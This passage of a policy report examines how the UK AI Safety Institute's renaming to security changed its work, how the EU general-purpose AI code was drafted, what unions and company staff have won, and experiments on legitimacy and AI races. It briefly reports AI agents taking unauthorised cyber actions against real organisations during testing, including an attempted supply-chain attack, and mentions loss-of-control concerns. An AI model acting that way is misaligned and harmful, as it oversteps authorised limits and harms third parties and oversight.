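Posts about misuse rose from 8% of the total to 28%, as one would expect of a security institute, but posts about loss of control rose about as much, from 4% to 25%. Part of both increases comes from a change in how the institute reports its work. In May 2024, for instance, a single post covered tests for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and it appears in the table as a general report.

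Work on society rose from 8% of the institute's posts before the renaming to 11% after. The later posts include an experiment on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants, and studies of whether chatbots misinform voters or flatter users. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study, run alongside the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common tasks. Birtwistle's fear of an exclusive focus on security therefore did not come true, though a study of productivity does not show who will lose a job.

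None of the 72 post titles mentions bias or discrimination, and neither do any of the 25 earlier ones. Posts may cover bias without naming it in the title, and the organisers at Bletchley did demonstrate class bias in a model. Still, bias was not a regular headline subject even when it was part of the remit. The government therefore seems to have withdrawn a promise to work on bias more than it ended an existing programme.

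The institute added social research after the renaming. Its 2025 agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for that year, covering dangers such as overreliance on AI and disruption to the labour market. When AISI introduced the team responsible, its examples included two that few people would call national security problems: chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm, and schools struggling with AI tools.

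The agenda's wording reflects the security frame. It lists changes in the labour market under "threats to economic stability", much as *Superintelligence Strategy* put automation under political stability. Persuasion also fits the frame easily, because a hostile state could use it. A hiring program that marks down women is harder to describe as a threat to stability, which may help explain why bias was easier to drop than other social harms.

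The timing of the cyber posts suggests another cause, the growing capability of AI models. All nine posts that deal mainly with AI's ability to attack or defend computer systems appeared in 2026, at least a year after the renaming. Research takes time, so the delay does not rule out an effect of the new remit. But the institute already had more than 80 automated cyber tests in May 2025, and the posts coincided with much more capable models. In April 2026 it reported a large improvement in multi-step attacks by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

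Counts of public posts also miss secret work. The 2025 agenda gives no details of research on dual-use science, which covers chemistry and biology, and only two posts deal mainly with those subjects. If unpublished research has grown faster than published research, the table understates the shift towards security.

### Where the grants went

AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards in April 2025 for research on making society safer as AI spreads. The subjects included misinformation, privacy, local government and the effect of automation on workers' skills. One project was to develop training on AI risks for union workers. Applications had opened four months before the renaming, so the awards partly reflect the old remit. But the institute made the final selection under its new name and could have rejected projects that did not look like security.

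The next scheme was narrower. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* described grants for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. AISI's *Grants* lists the earlier scheme as closed. Both schemes offered at most £200,000 per project, so the 20 social awards totalled at most £4 million.

Much more money went to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million in February 2026, almost seven times the maximum for the social grants. The largest of these schemes therefore addressed a danger that only the wider definition of security covers. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that losing control of advanced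 AI would be catastrophic and that the world must avoid it "at all costs".

The £27 million is weak evidence of the British government's own priorities, however, because it came from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The contributors included the Canadian and Australian institutes, which both still have "safety" in their names, so a government evidently did not need a security frame to support this research. The commitment may also be less steady than the total suggests. The February announcement promised another round that summer, but AISI later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

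OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also joined the coalition. The institute tests models from some of these companies, which is the kind of closeness Khlaaf warned about. The institute has still published unwelcome results. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institute has softened or withheld other findings.

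### Fewer ways in for the public

The 2023 plan suggested several ways the institute might involve outsiders. It could build platforms to collect the public's views on how companies train models and assess their risks, convene a diverse panel of experts, and support a process for the public to report harms. The government gave these as examples and had not promised any of them.

The 2025 agenda describes three ways for research to have an effect, none of which depends on the public: informing officials and national security partners, setting international protocols, and working with AI companies as a technical partner. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the renaming put civil society's concerns out of scope and left affected people with less of the access they need to challenge decisions. The research on jobs and persuasion shows that the first claim is too sweeping,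 but the second is more plausible. A union may now find that the institute studies its members' work without giving the union a say in what to study.

The effect on openness was mixed. The 2023 document promised to make the institute's work "available to the world", though it allowed for limits on sensitive results. In Munich, Kyle said Britain would share its test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. Yet in July 2026 the institute published a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It has also published more often since the renaming, between three and four posts a month compared with about two before, though much of that increase probably comes from having more staff.

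### The American institute becomes a centre for innovation

The American institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), drops "safety" but does not add "security". In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

CAISI's name reflected the emphasis on growth, but most of its tests still concerned security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' AI, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In Britain, the new name emphasised security, but the press release promised in its title to "unleash growth" and announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy.

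Bias is also missing from the risks Lutnick listed. Since it was left out under an innovation label as well as a security one, the security framing alone poorly explains why Britain removed it. Both governments wanted to look friendly to AI companies and were eager to say that their institutes would not police speech.

International bodies were also dropping the word "safety". The network of national institutes that Britain helped to found is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural tests, also points to the changing names of the AI summits. It says each change had its own cause, but together they moved the public emphasis away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. The names suggest a retreat from "safety" more than a common move towards "security". The British institute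 nevertheless kept testing models before release, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

### Security testing in 2026

Joint testing by Britain and the US has come to reflect international rivalry over AI. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly examined the American models OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reported in April 2026 that the US had withdrawn from joint testing. But three months later AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Governments can use such comparisons to judge which country is ahead as well as which models are dangerous. The assessment also matters for defence, because anyone who downloads an open model such as Kimi K3 can remove many of its safeguards.

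In another 2026 study, AISI estimated that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Officials could use these figures to argue for faster AI development, because the lead is shrinking, or for stronger defences, because criminals will soon have capabilities that only the best laboratories have now.

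Testing for attacks also caused an incident at the institute itself, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October 2026 AISI published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that others rely on. The institute has since tightened the security of its test environment and says more work remains.

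The incident makes it hard to separate misuse from loss of control, because the institute was measuring what a criminal could do with a model and the model caused harm with no criminal involved. It also shows that a body with security in its name and close ties to the security agencies can still fail to contain what it tests. To its credit, the institute disclosed the failure itself, which is how outsiders learned of it.

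In the US, intelligence officials gained influence over the broader policy when the director of national intelligence took charge of the Super Intelligence Force in October. That summer, by contrast, the British government had moved its institute to the Cabinet Office rather than to the defence or interior ministry. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government has the job of using AI to promote growth and improve public services.

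### How much the frame explains

The security frame explains the criminal misuse team better than it explains the other changes. The government announced the team and the frame together and gave the same reason for both, and the institute later published work on fraud and on child abuse images. But the problem was growing regardless of the frame. Kyle said that reports of AI-generated abuse material had quadrupled in a year, so a government with another frame might have set up a similar team elsewhere.

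Several other things changed at about the same time.

- **The government.** Conservative ministers wrote the 2023 remit, and Labour took office in July 2024. New ministers often rename what they inherit, but they do not usually leave most of its work in place, as Labour did here.
- **The growth agenda.** The renaming came weeks after a plan to expand AI across the economy, and Kyle assured companies that testing was "not a blocker to innovation". This was a change of emphasis, since the 2023 document already said the institute would help people adopt AI.
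- **The American alliance.** Britain had joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement earlier that week. The desire to please Washington could explain why Kyle took the trouble to disown work on free speech. The timing fits, but it does not prove that the US asked for anything.
- **The models.** Kyle told the chair of the Commons committee that the capabilities most relevant to national security had been rising clearly for 18 months. This probably explains much of the later work on cyberattacks and on agents that escape control, which the 2023 remit already covered.

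The frame's effect on bias is harder to judge. It gave ministers a respectable reason to drop the subject, but they also had motives in the growth agenda and the American alliance, and CAISI's remit suggests those could have been enough. The frame explains little about the institute's approach to loss of control beyond its choice of words. Renaming the institute probably changed its work slightly, with more on crime and no commitment on bias, while most of the growth in security research would probably have happened anyway.

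A yearly breakdown of the institute's staff and spending by type of risk would be a better test than a count of blog posts. It could show whether the security teams grew at the expense of the others in the months after February 2025, before the more capable models arrived.

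## What unions, campaign groups and AI company staff have changed

Outsiders' influence is easiest to measure when officials publish successive drafts, because readers can compare what each group asked for with what changed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three drafts before the final version of July 2025, making it the best documented case in AI safety. Unions and company staff, mostly without a formal role in drafting policy, have worked through contracts, state legislatures and open letters, and their results are harder to trace.

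### Who took part in drafting the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale threats to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act leaves the details vague, and the EU's code of practice supplies them. Companies need not sign the code, but they must obey the Act, and the European Commission set August 2026 as the start date for enforcing these duties with fines.

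Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. More than 1,400 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part in three rounds of consultation, and nearly 1,000 attended the online opening meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants could comment on drafts, but the experts decided what to include.

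Some participants had much better access to those experts than others. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which about 350 other organisations could not attend. In the general meetings, those organisations submitted questions through an app and voted on them. They could react to speakers with emojis but not unmute themselves. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible.

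Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous participants, but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) supports its main point about unequal access. The draft offered model developers dedicated workshops and said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society to some of them. However, BEUC, the European consumer federation, praised the chairs' openness in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), and Google complained privately that other participants heavily outweighed the developers.

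The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that supported the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. The investigation's sources said the consultants mainly organised meetings but also summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could weaken a submission without anyone noticing, although nobody has shown that this happened. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

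### What survived in the final code

The second draft put "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that companies had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked EU member states, in identical wording, to make it optional. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported that the third draft did so, leaving four compulsory risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

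The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, but not that they caused the change. The drafters had a legal reason for the change. They interpreted the Act as covering only risks from the most advanced capabilities, and thought that other laws dealt better with discrimination and privacy. The Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, disputed both claims in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but became more prejudiced against its speakers. It also pointed out that many other laws apply to online platforms or finished AI products, not the underlying models.

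Sixteen organisations and individuals then wrote to the responsible commissioner, asking the Commission to restore fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent to the list of systemic risks (CDT, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). The table compares this and three other demands with the final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

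| Demand | Made by | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put rights and child abuse material back in the list of systemic risks | CDT and 15 others | Optional | Companies must consider them, but need not always assess them fully |
| Make discrimination optional | Google, Microsoft | Optional | Companies must consider it, as above |
| Publish safety documents by default | CDT | Only where necessary to assess or reduce risks | Only where necessary, and in summary |
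| Remove measures against output that resembles copyrighted works | COMMUNIA | A measure on "memorisation" instead | No such measure for models |

Campaigners won back a requirement that companies look for these harms, but not that they test for them. A company that signs the final code must list possible risks, taking account of examples that include discrimination, privacy and child abuse material. It then decides which risks on its list are systemic. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, the condition CDT had objected to. The company could therefore list discrimination, conclude that it is not systemic and assess it no further. It must always treat the four compulsory risks as systemic. The code's examples do not mention jobs, though "economic security" might cover them.

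Campaigners lost the argument over publication. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the final rules left the public little ability to scrutinise companies' safety practices, although it considered the safety chapter as a whole much more rigorous than what companies were already doing. The result on outside testing is harder to judge because campaigners disagreed about the third draft. CDT thought the draft had strengthened independent assessment, while WITNESS, a human rights group, thought it had weakened it (*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). The final code requires outside evaluators, but it exempts models similar to ones already judged safe and companies that look for a qualified evaluator but can't find one.

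Civil society groups also disagreed about copyright. The European Writers' Council, the closest to a union among the 16 signatories, wanted authors to be able to find out whether companies had used their books. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for access to culture, opposed the output measures because they would have required filters that it considered a risk to fundamental rights. The measures were dropped, as COMMUNIA wanted, but the chair's stated reason for dropping the last one was that "memorisation" has no legal definition.

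The partial return of rights may instead be due to the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act. They wrote to the same commissioner in March 2025, and their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) said that making these risks voluntary "was never the intention". They could speak with authority about what the law meant, and the Commission still had to judge whether the code fulfilled it. The civil-society letter cited theirs in support. The politicians might have succeeded alone, or the campaigners' detailed objections might have helped persuade them to write. The drafters' notes could show which letter mattered more.

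Companies had leverage that campaigners lacked, because a voluntary code has little effect if no developer signs it. Meta said it would not sign without major changes, and eventually refused. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused American companies of still pressing for a weaker text just before publication. When Reporters Without Borders walked out in protest, the process continued without it. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be worse without them, even though they knew their presence made the code look more legitimate.

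Technical standards will supply more of the detail in EU rules, and the imbalance there may be greater. Most members of the responsible committee come from industry. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that civil-society groups are free to join, but often lack the money to do so or do not know they are allowed to.

### Public comments in three countries

Most people who want to influence AI policy can only send in a comment. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied what happened to such comments in the United States, Colombia and Australia. They grouped respondents by how they described themselves, examined how each government had publicised its consultation, and looked for evidence that officials had used the answers. They placed each government on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide.

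| Consultation | Open for comment | Submissions | Largest group | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, on open AI models | Five weeks, 2024 | 326 | Individuals, 74% | Published a report that did not explain how comments had influenced it |
| Colombia, on a plan for ethical AI | Nine days, 2024 | 73 | Academics, 58% | Published the final plan six days later with the same structure |
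| Australia, on responsible AI | Nine weeks, 2023 | 510 | Individuals, 36% of the public submissions | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group |

All three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but Aaronson and Moreno rated none of them "responsive". The American notice had 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

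Australia deserves a slightly better rating than it received. The government held 12 live events, and its response linked particular submissions to planned measures. After some people asked for specialist oversight, it appointed an advisory group to design AI safeguards. The group lasted only until September 2024, but its appointment is the study's clearest example of a comment leading to action.

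The study measures whether governments showed that they had listened, not whether comments influenced them. Colombia's ministry told the researchers that it had incorporated relevant contributions but did not identify any. In the US, many anonymous commenters defended open models, and the agency's report recommended against restricting them for the time being. The commenters may have persuaded the agency, or it may have already agreed with them. The study also cannot show whether unions did better than other groups, because the Colombian figures combine unions with the private sector.

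### Contracts, state laws and a letter to the White House

Unions that can strike can influence rules on AI without being invited to help write them. Hollywood writers and actors used strikes and collective bargaining to win rules on how studios could use AI with their scripts, voices and likenesses, as the law professor Kate Andrias describes in an opinion piece for The New York Times. Both the demands and the results are written down, so this is better evidence of influence than anything in the EU code. But the strikes were also about pay, and the studios had several reasons to settle. Hollywood unions also negotiate with the big studios as a group, whereas American law generally obliges an employer to bargain only with its own employees, so a call-centre union that won a similar clause would protect only one company's staff.

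Contracts like these govern how employers use AI, not how frontier models are tested. The AFL-CIO has turned to state legislatures to reach further. Its president, Liz Shuler, told Mueller that local union councils had mobilised members in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York because little was happening at the federal level. Shuler did not name a law that had passed as a result. Testing whether the campaigns had an effect would require comparing the federation's proposals with the laws passed in those states and in states where it had not campaigned.

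In October 2025 the AFL-CIO published principles on AI at work. In a 2026 letter, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, asked President Trump to follow them, according to FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*. The lawmakers wanted collective bargaining to be a central way for workers to shape AI, and asked the government to include labour groups in making policy. The letter's recipients included the labour secretary and the acting national security adviser.

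The two lawmakers named the federation's principles as the source for their letter. The letter had less effect on the White House, and Trump did not mention unions in his instructions to the Super Intelligence Force that October. Kelly and Fitzpatrick might have written something similar without the AFL-CIO's document, since both represent swing states, where a pro-worker position on AI may be popular.

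They also argued that helping workers benefit from AI would keep the country competitive and secure. People who treat AI as a labour issue can therefore argue in terms of national security too, though here doing so did not get unions onto the task force.

### Do unions distract from catastrophic risk?

The AFL-CIO's priorities lend some support to the worry that union members would crowd catastrophic risks off the agenda. In April 2026 Shuler presented a "workers-first AI agenda" that would limit surveillance, prevent discrimination by algorithms and give workers a say, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). In the federation's survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95% wanted humans to decide hiring, firing and pay. While 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, only 7% said their employers had told them it was.

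Bioweapons and loss of control do not feature in that account. Shuler did raise workplace safety, describing a worker who reported feeling ill, was told by an AI system to keep working or risk dismissal, and died. Shuler's remedy was to have a person with the common sense to overrule the system. People who fear loss of control also want humans to be able to overrule AI, but requiring a manager to approve each dismissal would not contain a model that hides what it is doing.

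Five months later, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, took a different line and put the most extreme risk first. In VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*, she says that warnings of rogue AI agents wiping out humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction".

Futurism noted that the teachers' federation had received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Weingarten still joined other union leaders and Senator Bernie Sanders at an event where Sanders renewed his call for a pause in AI development, so the money does not seem to have discouraged criticism. It could instead have drawn the union towards the donors' concerns, since Anthropic's chief executive was also warning about loss of control that September. The simplest explanation for the union's message is that AI agents had recently broken into other organisations'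 systems, which alarmed many people who had no funding from AI companies.

Two leaders' statements cannot show how a union member would behave on a safety board. The EU code is better evidence, although rights groups took part in it far more than unions did. All four compulsory risks remained after the rights groups' campaign, and the 16 signatories did not ask the Commission to remove any of them. The signatories included The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the risks of advanced AI.

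The final code lost some protection against serious threats. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the third draft had asked companies to work towards a stricter level of security and the larger ones to share their best testing methods. The drafters removed both commitments when they shortened the chapter. Pressure from companies for a lighter code explains the cuts better than pressure from rights groups, which had no reason to want weaker security.

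Union interests can still conflict with plans to slow AI. Sanders had proposed halting the construction of data centres, which developers need to train larger models. Shuler said no when asked about such a moratorium. Some AFL-CIO unions represent the workers who build data centres, and the federation wants those to be good union jobs. A safety board considering limits on computing power would have to take that interest into account, just as it would a chip company's.

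### Staff inside AI companies

Engineers at AI companies have inside knowledge, and they have bargaining power because they are expensive to replace. Their clearest success came in 2018, when Google staff campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They circulated an open letter, challenged executives at company meetings and organised online. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Bad publicity, much of it generated by the staff, may also have influenced the company.

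The victory covered one contract and left the wider policy unsettled. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified Pentagon work. They argued that Google could not otherwise be sure its AI would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Their demand challenges the national security framing, because secrecy would prevent the people who build a model from knowing how the military uses it.

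The following month, British staff at Google DeepMind decided to unionise, partly because of the company's military work. A union can protect people who speak up better than an open letter can, but it may not win control over which customers the company serves. In Britain, a union that gains recognition through the legal procedure can insist on negotiating only about pay, hours and holidays, so it could negotiate about military contracts only if Google agreed. Andrias wrote about the drive that same month, too early for it to have changed any contract.

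In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive supported the call. This does not prove that the letter influenced them, because the agent attacks had given executives a separate, strong reason to want slower development, and some may have agreed with their staff from the start. The US government did not take up the employees' idea, and the White House Accord that September set no common limit on the speed of development.

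In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the testing organisation METR. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

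Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the company's rules. Companies need to protect some information, including details that would help an attacker. But whatever the motive, the dismissals could deter other staff, as the three researchers said they feared. If staff become afraid to talk to evaluators, the outside reviews that companies have promised will be less informative.

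The EU code offers limited protection here. One of its examples of a healthy company culture is not retaliating against people who give "competent authorities" information about systemic risks. That phrase normally means public regulators, so it would cover a researcher who took a concern to the EU's AI Office but probably not one who took it to METR, a private organisation.

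## Experiments on inclusion, regulatory preferences and racing

Case studies can show that a group asked for something and later got it, but not what would have happened if the group had stayed silent. Experiments can test this kind of effect on a small scale. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the text.

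In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two packages that each have several features, such as two proposals for regulating AI. Researchers set each feature at random, so after thousands of choices they can estimate how much each feature adds to a package's popularity.

None of the experiments below varied both the framing and the membership of an AI safety forum. The evidence on membership comes mostly from climate policy. The largest experiment on AI asked participants what rules should achieve and who should write them.

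### Adding and removing civil society

*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three survey experiments on UN climate negotiations. The participants were a large international group of people who do small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

An experiment in Gampfer's *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* asked people to fill five places in their country's delegation to climate negotiations, choosing from a list of government agencies and outside organisations. Most gave two or three places to each group. It made no difference to their choices whether they had first read that negotiations should be transparent and representative, that they should produce an effective result, or neither. Gampfer concluded that people want civil society included,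 but not necessarily for the reasons its advocates usually give.

In another experiment, some participants read about an invented delegation made up only of officials, while others read about one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for how transparent and representative the talks would be, and for whether the delegation had the expertise to reach a good agreement.

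The remaining experiment, in which the membership changed, had very different results. Some participants rated a mixed delegation, then imagined that only officials would attend from the following year, and rated the talks again. Gampfer wrote that their ratings for transparency, representation and effectiveness all "fell dramatically". Other participants began with an officials-only delegation and then learned that civil society would join, and their ratings rose substantially. Gampfer's summary includes no figures for either change, so the changes are hard to compare with the effects in later studies.

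Part of this effect may come from the design, because people who answer the same questions twice, with one change in between, can guess that the change is supposed to matter. But the design also resembles real politics, where newspapers are more likely to report a forum's membership when it changes.

If the same is true of AI, a forum that has never had a union member may lose little public approval by continuing without one, while a forum that expelled a union would lose much more. A government could therefore avoid the larger loss by never offering a union a seat. The approval gained by adding a union might also fade as people got used to it, since participants gave almost no extra credit to a delegation that had been mixed from the start.

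Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives but rated environmental groups, scientific institutions and officials about the same. Bernauer and Gampfer count business associations as civil society, so removing the civil society representatives from the delegation also removed a business representative. Removing only the environmental group might have lowered the ratings further. The invented delegation had no trade unionist, so the experiments cannot show whether people would see a union more as a public interest group or as another special interest.

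Bernauer, Gampfer and colleagues (2017) later studied the question in China, where few civil-society organisations are independent of the government. Including civil-society groups rather than excluding them improved people's assessment of transparency by 14% and of representation by 24%. They suggest that more involvement could help China build support for its climate policy. People may, however, value the appearance of inclusion even when the groups cannot say no, which would help officials who want only token participation. But respondents may also have imagined groups more independent than most that exist.

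### Procedure and performance

The case for wider membership depends partly on whether people care how a body works as well as what it achieves. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) tested this on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in autumn 2016. Participants read one favourable sentence about an international organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a sentence.

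Each participant did this for the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The table combines the three.

| What the sentence praised | Procedure or performance | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
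| Equal distribution of benefits | Performance | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Performance | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

On average, sentences about performance raised confidence by 0.43 points and sentences about procedure by 0.38, so neither clearly mattered more. The largest effect was about the same size as the gap between the control group's confidence in the UN on security and its confidence in the IMF. Dellmuth and colleagues think the experiment understates the effect in real life, where people hear such statements repeatedly and react more strongly to bad news. But participants gave their ratings straight after reading, and the effect may have worn off by the next day.

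The results on military conflict are the most relevant to the security frame. Only the two sentences about democracy, one on public meetings and one on democracy within countries, had statistically significant effects in that area. People evidently still care about openness when the subject is war, which is when officials have the best reasons to meet in private. The results don't show that people care less about competence, because only about 820 people read each sentence and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of similar size.

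On climate change, none of the six sentences had a significant effect. That fits the small difference between Bernauer and Gampfer's two unchanging delegations, but there are other explanations. The Paris climate agreement was less than a year old, so people may already have had firm opinions. They may also demand less of a body with little power to bind anyone.

"Open" in this experiment meant holding meetings in public, and the experiment's wording did not mention seats for outside groups. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for publishing a forum's proceedings than for adding members.

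*Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?*, by Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, found that people seemed to judge international bodies more by how well they worked and what they achieved than by how much authority they had. By that reasoning, the public might accept an AI institute that could block a dangerous model as readily as one that could only advise.

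### What people want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment on AI with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- The aim was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation.
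- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Changing a proposal's aim from innovation to safety made people 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose it. They chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People preferred governments to firms, and international rules to national ones, by 2.9 points each.

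These averages combine countries with very different results. In the table, a negative number means people leaned towards the other option, and an asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| US | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
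| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The preference for safety varied little between uses of AI, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. The preference for government over firms was 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but close to zero in the workplace. Support for international rules was strongest in warfare, at 5.0 points, and about 2 points in the other two.

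The result on warfare counts against the view that military danger calls for a national effort. That result does not hold in China or the United States, the two countries supposedly racing. On this issue, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

The preferences were also weaker than the choices suggest. When people rated each proposal from 1 to 7, a safety aim added only about 0.2 points, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint on average. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably weakened the measured preferences rather than creating them.

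Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the current American approach, which emphasizes innovation, self-regulation and national rules, is close to the least popular combination. That is a fair reading of the choices, but no proposal came with a warning that it would delay a useful product or let a rival country move ahead, even though the introductions mentioned productivity and battlefield advantage among AI's benefits. Those risks are the main arguments against strict rules, and someone who found them convincing might have chosen differently.

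The experiment did not vary whether unions or civil-society groups had seats. It also included no government below the national level, so it provides no evidence on devolved governments. It is more relevant to company-run bodies, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Americans would probably prefer a government body, but only slightly. The lack of a preference in the workplace is harder to interpret, because people had to choose between the government and technology firms. Some might have preferred a body with union members, as the TUC's polling suggests.

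The results also do not favour either frame. "AI harms" could mean a hiring program that rejects women or a model that helps someone make a bioweapon, and a security agency and a rights group would both say they put people's safety first.

Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. They had not planned this analysis, and the first group is much broader than AI policymakers. But most people in AI safety forums would belong to it, so a panel of professionals may value safety less than the public does. Adding other members could correct for this, which counts against the fear that outsiders would make a forum less careful.

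### An AI race in the laboratory

Abiri's argument that race rhetoric weakens regulation depends on how people behave when they believe a rival may overtake them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied this with a game played for money. Participants, recruited online and matched in pairs, each acted as a company developing a technology. The Future of Life Institute funded some of Han's work on the subject.

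In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more for the round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Winners who had chosen unsafe development risked a "setback", which wiped out all their earnings from the game. The risk rose with how often they had chosen it. It was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for those who had chosen it every time, and half that for those who had chosen it half the time.

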